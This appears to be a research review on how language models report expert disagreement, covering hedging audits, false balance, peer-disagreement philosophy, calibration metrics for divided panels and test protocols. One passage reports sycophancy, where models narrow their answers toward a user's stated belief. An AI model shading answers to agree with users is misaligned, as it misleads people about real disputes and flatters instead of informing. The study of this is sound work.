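Counting hedging words is the simplest way to check whether an answer admits doubt. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a count in a test of automated auditing methods. The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash search for kinds of disputed question that GPT-4o mini tends to answer with no hedging words. Disputed questions include whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the Bronze Age collapse. A kind of question counted as a finding if the evidence showed that more than 33% of the answers to it were unhedged.

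With 600 questions per run, their method reported about 12 such patterns on average, and nearly all held up on 100 new questions. A simpler method, asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own behavior, produced 7.5 claims per run. Fewer than one of these held up, so the model's own descriptions were not a reliable way to learn when it fails to hedge.

The audit shows that unhedged answers to disputed questions are easy to find in GPT-4o mini, but not how common they are, because the search targeted them. The model is also several generations old, and the 33% threshold is the researchers' assumption about how often a well-calibrated model may leave out hedges. The table uses the three invented answers about the chemical to show a more basic problem. Its results depend on the assumptions that the hedging words are terms such as "may" and "possibly", and that toxicologists recognize their own position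 when they read it.

| Answer | Hedging words? | Toxicologists' positions covered | Does the reader learn the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Yes | 1 of 3 (the undecided) | No |
| List | No | 3 of 3 | No |
| Breakdown | No | 3 of 3 | Yes |

A count of hedging words favors the least informative answer, and a count of positions can't distinguish the list from the breakdown.

An assistant that hedged every answer would pass the audit perfectly, but it would present settled questions as open, for example by writing that smoking "may" cause lung cancer and that views differ. Readers also couldn't use its caution to tell which questions are disputed. Madras and colleagues say their hedging tests also cover settled topics, but they report results only for disputed ones.

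The remaining evidence on invented disagreement is indirect. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models asked to count the distinct opinions in a debate tended to find too many. They also misread passages in which a writer concedes a point to the other side. A model that mistakes a concession for a separate position might tell users about a camp that doesn't exist. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied arguments, 40% to 52% of the arguments they produced matched nothing the human writers had said. But each debate had only about five writers, so many of those arguments probably have supporters elsewhere.

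Igoe and colleagues describe the models in their study as "underconfident", meaning that the models' probabilities for the hypotheses were too low, not that the models hedged too much. A model that gives 10% to hypotheses of which 30% prove true is underconfident in this sense, but it also overestimates the chance that they are false. Half of the hypotheses in the study were true by design. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly, so part of the error was a low starting estimate rather than excessive caution about the evidence.

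### When the user has already taken a side

Users often reveal what they think, for example by asking why regulators are ignoring a dangerous chemical. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that when a prompt revealed the user's belief, models' answers systematically covered fewer of the claims people make in natural discussions. The researchers measured this by collecting many people's responses from such discussions, breaking them into separate claims and checking how many each answer covered. They attribute the drop to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

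If answers move towards each user's opinion, they would differ between users, but no single answer would show disagreement. Suppose 100 people ask about the chemical, of whom 60 already think it is harmful, 30 think it is safe and 10 are unsure. A fully sycophantic assistant would agree with each of them. Its answers would match the toxicologists' 60/30/10 split, and a researcher who pooled them would find no narrowing. Yet no user would learn that toxicologists disagree, and the match would be a coincidence, because the split would come from the users' own opinions.

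Lower coverage doesn't prove that this happens, since an answer could lose claims from both sides. A more convincing test would give a model the same disputed question from users with opposite beliefs, then compare the verdicts and the arguments each answer omits. Mammen and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it attributed the endorsement to a third person. It therefore doesn't show whether a model defers in the same way to a user who mentions being a physician, which matters for professionals who consult assistants about disputes in their own fields.

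## When should a model report the split, and when should it give a verdict?

A verdict is sometimes more useful than an answer that sets out every position. A parent who asks whether to throw away a plastic bottle containing a disputed chemical has to make a decision, and may not know what to do when told that toxicologists are split 60/30/10. But someone drafting a safety rule for the chemical may need that split more than a model's opinion.

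### The case for a verdict

People often ask models for a judgment, and a judgment that pools many opinions is usually better than one person's. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

Part of the advantage of pooling estimates is arithmetic. Suppose three toxicologists put the chance that a chemical is harmful at 90%, 60% and 30%, and it proves harmful. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The squared error of their average estimate, 60%, is 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three estimates, and it would be the same if the chemical proved safe. The pooled estimate's squared error is never larger than the experts' average squared error, and the difference grows as the experts disagree more. The pooled estimate can be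 worse than the best expert's, but a user rarely knows in advance who that is. A model that answers "about 60% likely to be harmful" has pooled the estimates for the user, who would have to do it themselves if given a list of three opinions.

Reporting every view can also mislead, and the best-known evidence comes from newspapers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff analyzed 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although climate scientists had largely accepted the human contribution. Journalists have since changed their practice. McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined newspaper articles from five countries, published from 2005 to 2019, and judged that about 90% represented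 the science accurately.

In experiments by Imundo and Rapp (2021), people who read falsely balanced accounts of climate change underestimated how much scientists agree, and a statement about the weight of the evidence helped to correct this. These findings are a reason not to give each side equal space, but a model could still report the split by stating how much support each view has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this remedy, though they warn that models have struggled to apply it.

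They also suggest when a single answer is enough. They count an answer as *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model would then give the full range of views only when no answer counts as correct. Because of the "or" in the second definition, a popular belief could count as reasonable even if the evidence against it is strong. For scientific questions, relying on the evidence and on people who have studied it would be safer.

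### The case for reporting the split

A verdict can hide the assumptions behind it. For instance, the models put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, but experts rate that risk very differently depending on how fast they expect AI to improve. A user who doesn't know which assumptions a model made can't adjust its verdict for the ones they disagree with.

Sometimes the hidden assumption is the meaning of a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can settle on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations without telling the user, and gives "harmful" as an example. For the chemical, "harmful" might mean harmful to factory workers who breathe it for years or to people who drink from the bottle. Even with the second meaning, someone has to decide how many extra illnesses per million people count as harm. If 60 toxicologists are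 thinking of workers and 30 of consumers, they may agree on every fact. Reporting only the 60/30/10 split would hide this just as a verdict would, so an answer has to explain why the toxicologists differ.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a similar problem with an online assistant from the US tax authority, which asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and gives them an answer. Taxpayers may rely on that answer and learn later that courts disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that such a user may need "a brief map of the gray zone" instead.

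People and institutions also settle ambiguous questions all the time, so the paper gives several reasons why models are different. A model is cheap and always available, so its way of settling a question reaches far more people. Users may be more inclined to treat its polished answer as final than as one opinion among several. A court or medical body also has identifiable members and procedures for challenging its decisions, which a chatbot's answer usually lacks. If many models settle a question the same way, people may come to think it was never open. The paper supports these claims with arguments and examples but doesn't measure how often users are misled. It also concedes that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful.

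To see the effect of scale, suppose 1,000 people each ask a different toxicologist about the chemical, and each toxicologist independently has a 60% chance of being right. About 400 people will get the wrong answer, but they can discover the dispute by comparing answers. If all 1,000 instead ask the same model, which also has a 60% chance of being right, they will all get the right answer or all get the wrong one. The expected number of wrong answers is still 400, but comparing answers no longer reveals the dispute. The argument is much weaker if the model is 99% likely to be right, because the expected number of wrong answers is then only ten.

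### One hundred opinions or five

Whether a divided panel can justify 99% confidence depends on how independent its members are. Take a panel of 100 experts who split 60 to 40, with nobody undecided, and assume that each expert is right 60% of the time. If the majority is right, the probability of this particular set of votes is 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰. If the minority is right, it is 0.4⁶⁰ × 0.6⁴⁰. Dividing the first by the second gives

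(0.6/0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325.

Each minority vote cancels one majority vote, and the remaining 20 votes count as much as 20 experts who all agree. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, the odds are now about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the majority.

Now suppose the 100 experts rely on only five independent studies, with 20 experts following each. Three studies point one way and two the other, which also produces a 60–40 vote. If each study has a 60% chance of being right, the odds that the majority is right are only 1.5 to 1. The table gives these results and some variations.

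| What the 60–40 split rests on | Odds for the majority | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent experts, each right 60% of the time | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |
| 100 independent experts, each right 51% of the time | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 20 independent studies, split 12 to 8, each right 60% of the time | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 independent studies, split 3 to 2, each right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
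| The same 5 studies, but one on the minority's side is right 90% of the time | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the last row, the majority is probably wrong. Its three studies multiply the odds in its favor by 1.5³, or about 3.4, but the minority's two studies multiply the odds against the majority by 1.5 × 9, or 13.5. A large, careful trial can outweigh several weaker studies, no matter how many experts cite them.

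Most of this information can disappear even if experts don't copy one another. If the errors of *n* experts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is about as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of only 0.19, 100 experts are equivalent to about five independent ones. Toxicologists who went to similar graduate schools, use the same strain of rat and read the same journals could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

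The starting odds also matter. If only one in 20 such chemicals is harmful and the majority calls this one harmful, the five studies leave the probability of harm at about 7%. With 100 independent experts, the probability would still be above 99%.

A survey of experts usually reports the votes but not the number of independent studies behind them, so a reader who learns only that experts split 60 to 40 can't tell which row applies. The case for a verdict is strongest when a model has information about those studies that the reader lacks. It can sometimes find this information in the literature, for example by checking how many papers on one side cite the same animal experiment. If the model can't tell which row applies either, it has little basis for a confident verdict and should probably report the split and explain what is unknown.

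### Is a model a peer of the experts?

Philosophers have long debated what a person should believe after learning that an *epistemic peer*, someone with equally good evidence and judgment, disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), Christensen imagines two equally reliable friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, and that neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own.

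Elga defends a more general rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before thinking about the disputed question, you estimate your chance of being right if you and another person disagreed about it. Once you do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence in your own answer. It is 50% if the other person is a peer, and 10% if they are right nine times out of ten when the two of you disagree. Elga adds that further opinions should count only to the extent that they are independent of those already considered, which is the point of the five-study example.

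Kelly objects, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that this gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose the studies of a chemical support a 20% chance of harm. One toxicologist reads them correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads them and says 80%. If they both move to 50%, the first has abandoned a well-supported estimate because of the other's mistake. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence, but thinks people should weigh it together with the studies, so the toxicologist who read them correctly may be entitled to stay closer to 20%.

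A language model is not clearly anyone's peer. It has processed far more papers than any toxicologist, but it has never run an experiment. Most of what it can write about the chemical comes from the toxicologists, so its agreement with the 60 is not independent evidence that they are right.

Elga's rule still applies to non-peers, and for a model it depends on how often the model turned out to be right when it disagreed with most experts in the past. If it was right 20% of the time, a model that leans towards "safe" when most experts say "harmful" should give "safe" a probability of about 20%. This favors verdicts close to the experts' pooled opinion. But the record would have to come from questions that were once contested, and a high score on textbook questions isn't a good substitute.

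Kelly's view leaves more room for an independent verdict. If all 60 toxicologists rely on one study, and a model correctly identifies a contaminated control group in it, the model can reasonably disagree with them. But a model could give an equally confident verdict after misreading the study. Igoe and colleagues found that models overreact to individual experimental results, which is a reason for caution. A user can check such a verdict only if the answer describes the flaw and makes clear that most toxicologists have reached the opposite conclusion.

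Either view also requires deciding whose opinions count. Elga observes that in moral and political disputes, people often don't regard their opponents as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. Excluding one camp of experts from a model's answer for that reason would already mean taking a side in the dispute.

### What the published rules leave open

Developers and governments have begun to write rules for such questions. The most relevant rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is "Assume an objective point of view". In it, OpenAI asks the assistant to describe significant views fairly and to give each attention in proportion to its credible support, which should prevent false balance. In a passage about avoiding mistakes, OpenAI also recommends "expressing uncertainty" and giving people what they need "to make their own informed decisions".

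The objectivity rule is only a default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists it as a "user-level" rule in an earlier edition of the spec, meaning that users or developers can explicitly override it. A user could therefore override it by writing "skip the debate and tell me what you think". OpenAI does not specify what the assistant should do when someone simply asks, "Is it harmful?"

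Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The instruction is in a passage about political and social topics, so it is unclear how far it applies to a technical dispute in toxicology. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.

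Other parts of the constitution favor verdicts. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to have calibrated confidence even where this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". It considers "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy. But it also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, promoting its own views could contribute to "a homogenization of views", a concern Gur-Arieh and colleagues also raise. Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to balance these aims case by case. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice.

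The US government's rules are shorter, but they bind vendors by contract. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructs federal agencies to apply two principles when they buy language models. Under "truth-seeking", models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct violations. The Department of Energy (2026) later issued a letter on applying the principles to its own purchases.

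The memorandum doesn't restrict what companies offer the public, and it exempts national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it, but that deadline doesn't affect the July 2025 executive order that the two principles come from. Vought doesn't define "reliable" or explain how a model should acknowledge uncertainty, so a model might satisfy the rule by saying "the evidence is mixed" without giving a full account of the split. Agencies may ask vendors how they instruct a model to respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation, but they don't have to.

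All of these rules require someone, often the model, to judge whether a question is contested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which several models applied constitutional rules from Anthropic to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counts as humanity's benefit. "Consensus" and "reliable information" are less vague than that, but two models could still disagree about whether a 60/30/10 split is a lack of consensus or a majority with some dissent.

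A model could answer a question about the chemical with "toxicologists are split 60/30/10" or "probably harmful, though many toxicologists disagree", and either answer seems compatible with all three sets of rules. The rules don't explicitly require a model to consider how many independent studies lie behind the split. Anthropic's requirement of calibrated confidence comes closest, because a calibrated model would have to answer differently at odds of 3,325 to 1 than at 1.5 to 1.

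## How should calibration be tested when no answer is settled?

Testing a model's calibration normally requires an answer key, which contested questions don't have yet. Many researchers therefore count the majority's answer as correct, as Gürdal and Torul did with the economists' votes.

### When the majority counts as correct

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, illustrate the problem by imagining a model that always reports the split exactly. If 60 of 100 toxicologists consider a chemical harmful and 40 consider it safe, this model gives "harmful" a probability of 60%. When the majority's answer is counted as correct, the model's accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is only 60%, so its calibration error on such questions is 0.40. It could reduce that error only by overstating the size of the majority.

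They confirmed this with ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom", and the second sentence says that she is sewing. Thirty-five people chose "implies", 34 "contradicts" and 31 "neither". On one part of the collection, predictions that exactly matched the vote shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its error to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

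Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's distribution over answers with people's, one question at a time. The strictest of their three proposed measures is total variation distance. The other two compare the distributions' entropies and check whether both rank the answers in the same order.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the expected calibration error but compute it against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. In an artificial example, annotators split 70/30 on one group of items and agreed on the rest. Adjusting a model's temperature to fit the majority's answers cut the usual error from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against random annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The standard remedy for overconfidence had made the model more overconfident about the divided items. (The paper's name for a random annotator's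 answer is the "true label", which is confusing here, because a randomly chosen toxicologist may be wrong.)

This version, like the measure in the economists' study, averages over many questions, so a model could have zero error even if its answers gave no information about which questions are contested.

The choice of test can also reverse a ranking of models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained copies of a small model on ChaosNLI, some on the majority's answers and others on the full set of votes. The copies trained on the majority's answers had lower calibration error when measured against those answers (0.036 against 0.098). But when the test used the full set of votes, the copies trained on the votes did better on all four of Kohli's measures, including how strongly the model's uncertainty correlated with people's disagreement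 (0.64 against 0.49).

This work applies only partly to expert disputes, such as one among toxicologists over a chemical's effect on the liver, because the answer doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. Whether weaving counts as sewing does depend on how people use the words, so the 100 votes may be all there is to know about it.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single set of probabilities can't adequately represent both a model's chance of being right and the share of people who would give each answer. With an assistant, a researcher can at least ask separately what share of toxicologists consider a chemical harmful and how likely it is to be harmful.

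### Scoring a stated share

The first of those questions can be scored without knowing the truth. Suppose a share *p* of experts answers "yes" and the model states a share *q*. Pick one expert at random, and count the answer as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The *Brier score* is the squared difference between *q* and that number, so lower is better. It is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

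*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model can affect only the first term, which is zero when it states the panel's exact share. The second term measures how divided the experts are. With *p* = 0.6, a model that states 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and one that states 1 has 0.40. The exact report now scores better than the exaggerated one, unlike in the usual calibration test.

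If experts split 60/40 on a question, a model that states 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, only 0.01 worse than a model that states 0.6. When a panel is nearly evenly divided, the score therefore barely distinguishes an accurate report of the split from a default answer of 0.5. Scores for different questions are also hard to compare unless the researcher subtracts *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of experts who agree with the claim, because this term is 0.24 for a 60/40 panel but less than 0.05 for a 95/5 one.

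Total variation distance also rewards exaggeration when a researcher has only one expert's answer per question. Its expected value is then *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the share of experts who give an answer and *q* is the probability the model states for it. With *p* = 0.6, a model that states 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.48, while one that states 1 gets a better score of 0.40. The distance is safe to use only with the shares from a whole panel, which is how Baan and colleagues use it.

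A model gets its best expected Brier score against a random expert by stating the panel's split, even if the evidence supports a different probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of harm at 95% because it correctly gives a large new trial more weight than most of the toxicologists do. Against the 60/40 panel, its answer scores 0.36, much worse than the 0.24 for an answer of 60%. If the chemical later proves harmful, the Brier score against the outcome is 0.0025 for the 95% answer and 0.16 for the 60% answer. A researcher should therefore use the panel score only for answers to questions about the panel.

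### How close could a perfect model get?

A panel is usually a sample from a larger field, so its share is only an estimate. Suppose 60% of all toxicologists consider a chemical harmful, and a researcher polls 40 of them at random. The standard error of the panel's share is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.08.

If 60% of a field would answer "harmful", about 95% of randomly drawn 40-expert panels would have between 45% and 75% giving that answer. Even a model that states the field's true 60% would miss the panel's figure by about six percentage points on average. An evenly divided field would also produce a panel with at least 24 of 40 experts answering "harmful" about 13% of the time, so one question put to 40 experts can't reliably distinguish a 60/40 field from an evenly divided one. Halving the standard error would take 160 experts.

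*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) uses the term *noise floor* for the distance that a perfect model would be expected to score. The paper estimates it with a formula and by splitting the respondents into two random halves, whose answers differ only by chance. For a yes-or-no question, the two halves typically differ from each other by about twice as much as the whole panel differs from the field. A researcher who splits a panel of 40 this way should therefore halve the measured difference to estimate the noise floor.

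Baan and colleagues built a similar baseline by drawing 20 of the 100 human votes on each sentence pair and treating them as a model's answer. These samples came much closer to the full vote than RoBERTa did, with or without the temperature adjustment. The 20 votes were also counted in the 100, which slightly favors the human samples, but the gap was far too large for this overlap to explain.

The number of experts needed also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In Kohli's training experiments, about ten annotators per item gave most of the improvement in matching the shares, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. These figures come from training on sentence pairs, and Kohli doesn't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere.

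None of these corrections helps if the panel is unrepresentative. If worried toxicologists are more likely to reply, a larger panel will give a more precise estimate but still overstate the share of toxicologists who are worried.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Before comparing a model's probabilities with anything else, a researcher should check that they are consistent with one another. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with four options. They presented each option in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Because exactly one option is correct, the four confidences should sum to 100%.

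When the prompt presented each option as the model's own earlier answer, the model's stated confidence in the options added up to about 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it. When the prompt presented the same options as the user's answers, the total was 135% to 243%. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 percentage points more confident in answers attributed to itself.

The first set of totals probably exaggerates the inconsistency in normal use. A model shown B as its own earlier answer might reasonably infer that it had a reason for choosing B, and the experiment did the same with A, C and D. But the totals were also well above 100% when the answers came from the user. The questions had known answers, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to more subjective tasks.

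Suppose a model puts the chance that a chemical is harmful at 80%, and in a separate conversation puts the chance that it is *not* harmful at 60%. The second answer implies a 40% chance of harm, so the model's calibration score would depend on which question the researcher asked.

Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the chemical is harmful and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it isn't. Together the tickets cost $1.40 and return exactly $1, so the buyer loses 40 cents whether or not the chemical is harmful. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured a model's incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit from betting against it. They found substantial incoherence on events based on stock returns, and more when the events had richer logical relationships.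 Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. The method doesn't require known outcomes, so it works equally well on questions that may stay open for decades.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on rescaling the numbers by dividing each by their total, which would turn 80% and 60% into 57% and 43%. When researchers asked separately about each of three mutually exclusive labels, the probabilities from a system called Jev summed to 1.14 on average, while those from Qwen3.8-27B summed to 0.71. Even after rescaling, both systems' probabilities differed from the ones they gave when choosing among all three labels at once, and rescaling couldn't show which way of asking gave better information.

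Passing a coherence check is only a minimum requirement. A model that gives 50% to "harmful" and 50% to "not harmful" for every chemical would pass, but its answers would be useless for distinguishing harmful chemicals from harmless ones.

### A test protocol

For a fair test, researchers first define a panel by deciding in advance who counts as an expert, and they record each member's answer rather than only the totals. Wu and Bodhwani show why individual answers matter with a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, one 80% in favor of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures matches the combined 50/50 split but has a total variation distance of 0.6 from each group. A model could similarly swap the views of university and industry toxicologists. The researchers should also ask the experts to estimate how the panel will split, because without a human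 comparison nobody can say whether a model's ten-point error is large.

The questions should be newer than the models' training data, or at least the expert panel's answers should be unpublished. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a private 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which the models are unlikely to have trained on. If any of the models can search the web, the experts' answers must stay offline until every model has finished.

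The test should include some settled questions as controls. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested a dozen or so older models on ChaosNLI. On the 100 items that divided people most, the model closest to the human votes was Stable Vicuna, which was among the least accurate on the full dataset and did little better than chance on one part of it. Lee and colleagues call its success a coincidence, but any model that guesses will look good where people are evenly split. Controls with near-unanimous answers would reveal that it was guessing.

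Calibration tests should include a simple baseline. Moon and colleagues compared each model with a forecast that predicted the overall distribution of human answers for every condition. No model beat this forecast for the number of packets people bought, although the models reproduced differences between conditions fairly well. For a panel of experts, the equivalent baseline would use the panel's average split across all questions as the forecast for each one.

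Researchers should choose their measures before seeing any results, because measures can disagree, and anyone choosing afterwards could report either conclusion. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of security surveys, one measure made the models' distributions look close to the human ones, while another showed large mismatches for most models.

Researchers should ask each question in several wordings and with the options in every order. Averaging the answers removes some accidental effects of wording and order, but it can also hide a preference for one option label, so researchers should also report how much the answers varied between versions.

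**Four outputs** then need separate scores:

- *Repeated answers.* The researchers ask the question many times in fresh conversations at a stated temperature. Token probabilities are not a safe shortcut. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Stable Vicuna's distance from the human votes was 0.38 when they used its token probabilities and 0.57 when they sampled its answers.
- *Stated expert shares.* The model estimates how the panel voted, and the researchers use the Brier score above. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly separates prompts that ask for one answer from prompts that ask for a probability for each option, and runs each twice to measure random variation.
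- *The model's own probability.* The model states how likely the claim is to be true, after a coherence check.
- *The wording.* The model answers an ordinary question such as "Is this chemical harmful?" People read the answer and estimate what share of toxicologists would say "harmful". Their estimates can then get the same Brier score as the stated shares, which a count of hedging words doesn't allow.

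Testers should ask the model to state its probability as a number, rather than read it from the probabilities the model assigns to option letters. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) had 17 models predict facts such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, from census data such as age and sex. The answers were known, but the census data didn't determine them, so a good forecaster would often be unsure. When probabilities were read from the option letters, base models overstated this uncertainty and post-trained models understated it. Post-trained models were much better calibrated when they stated a number. Tasks like this can also show whether a model can express a well-founded 60% before it is tested on questions with no settled answer.

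In the last step, the researchers store every probability and score it when its question resolves, for example when a large trial settles whether a chemical is harmful. They should also score the panel's vote shares, which are calibrated only if options with 60% of the votes prove correct 60% of the time (*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, 2026). If 60% majorities are right 85% of the time, a model that gives the vote share as its own probability will be underconfident, even if it predicts that share accurately.

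### Four questions and three models

To see what the separate scores add, suppose 40 toxicologists vote on whether four new chemicals are harmful at a given dose. They nearly agree on A and B but are divided on C and D. Three invented models take the test:

- **Bold** takes the majority's side on every question and assumes that almost all experts do too.
- **Bland** treats every question as evenly split.
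- **Mute** can estimate the panel's split fairly well but mentions it only when asked.

The table gives the percentage for "harmful" in each output. For written answers, this is the readers' average estimate of the share of toxicologists who would say "harmful". The last two columns give the average Brier score against a randomly chosen panel member, and the first row gives the best possible scores.

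| Output | A | B | C | D | Score, settled (A, B) | Score, contested (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's votes | 95 | 5 | 60 | 30 | 0.048 | 0.225 |
| Bold, repeated answers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| Bold, stated shares | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.318 |
| Bold, written answers | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.318 |
| Bland, all three outputs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
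| Mute, repeated answers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| Mute, stated shares | 90 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0.050 | 0.228 |
| Mute, written answers | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.290 |

A test with only contested questions would make Bland look good, because its score of 0.250 is close to the best possible 0.225. On the settled questions, Bland also scores 0.250 while the other two models score about 0.05, which shows that Bland's answers contain no information about the panel.

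Bold and Mute give identical answers under repeated sampling, so a study could distinguish them by their stated shares but not by their verdicts alone. Mute's estimates for C and D are each five points off, which is less than the standard error of a 40-person panel, so its score is as good as could be expected from a perfect model. But a reader of Mute's ordinary answer about C would think that 90% of toxicologists agree with it. Mute's developers need to change what it writes, while Bold's developers would first have to find out whether their model has any information about the split.

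Bold would score better on the usual calibration test than a model that reported the panel's shares exactly. Suppose each model's own probabilities match the shares it states, and the majority's answer counts as correct. Bold is then right on all four questions with 95% confidence, so its error is 0.05. The other model is also right on all four, but its confidences are 95%, 95%, 60% and 70%, so its error is 0.20.

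Years later, new trials settle C and D. Suppose Mute had given an 80% chance of harm for C and 20% for D, and Bland 50% for both. If C proves harmful and D safe, the average Brier scores against the outcomes are 0.0025 for Bold, 0.04 for Mute and 0.25 for Bland. If both prove harmful, they are 0.45 for Bold, 0.34 for Mute and 0.25 for Bland. Changing one outcome reverses the ranking, so two resolved questions are far too few to judge calibration.

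Twenty resolved questions would be enough to detect a model as overconfident as Bold might be. If its 95% confidence were justified, it would get about 19 of them right, and the chance of getting 14 or fewer would be below one in 1,000. Detecting a model that claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time would take roughly 100 questions. Both figures assume that the questions are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same laboratory method decided many of them. The first questions to be resolved may also be easier, so a model that does well on them could still be badly calibrated on disputes that last for decades.

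## What makes models report disagreement more faithfully?

The remedy depends on why a model fails to report a split in expert opinion. If the model can estimate how toxicologists, for example, are divided but doesn't mention it in ordinary answers, a better prompt may be enough. If it has no information about the split, a prompt can only produce a guess, and developers would have to change the training.

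### Ask for the split before the verdict

The simplest method is to ask how expert opinion is divided before asking for the model's own judgment. For example, a user could first ask what share of toxicologists hold each view on whether a chemical is harmful, and what survey or evidence the figures rest on. The order could matter because a model predicts each word from the words before it, so if it has already answered "Yes, it is harmful", it may produce shares that fit that answer.

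Most of the evidence compares a model's repeated answers to a question with its estimate of the share of people who would give each answer. *CogGym* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on experiments on human cognition and measured how far its answers diverged from people's (0 is a perfect match). For experiments presented as text, the median divergence was 0.29 when the model answered ten times and 0.11 when it stated the whole distribution of answers. The improvement was smaller for images (0.29 to 0.14) and videos (0.34 to 0.23).

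Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models on texts that several people had labeled, for example as hateful or not. In 98.3% of 120 comparisons on texts that had divided people, models came closer to the human split when they estimated the share of people choosing each label than when they labeled the text repeatedly and their answers were tallied. However, the repeated answers usually predicted the majority's label better.

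Both studies took only ten repeated answers, which puts that method at a disadvantage. With ten answers, even a perfect simulation of an evenly divided group would miss the true split by about 12 percentage points on average. But the repeated answers in *CogGym* also varied much less than people's answers did, and collecting more of them would not fix that.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate across nine tasks when they stated the distribution of responses than when they simulated individuals, but models built to imitate human behavior were an exception. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating individuals and last at stating the distribution.

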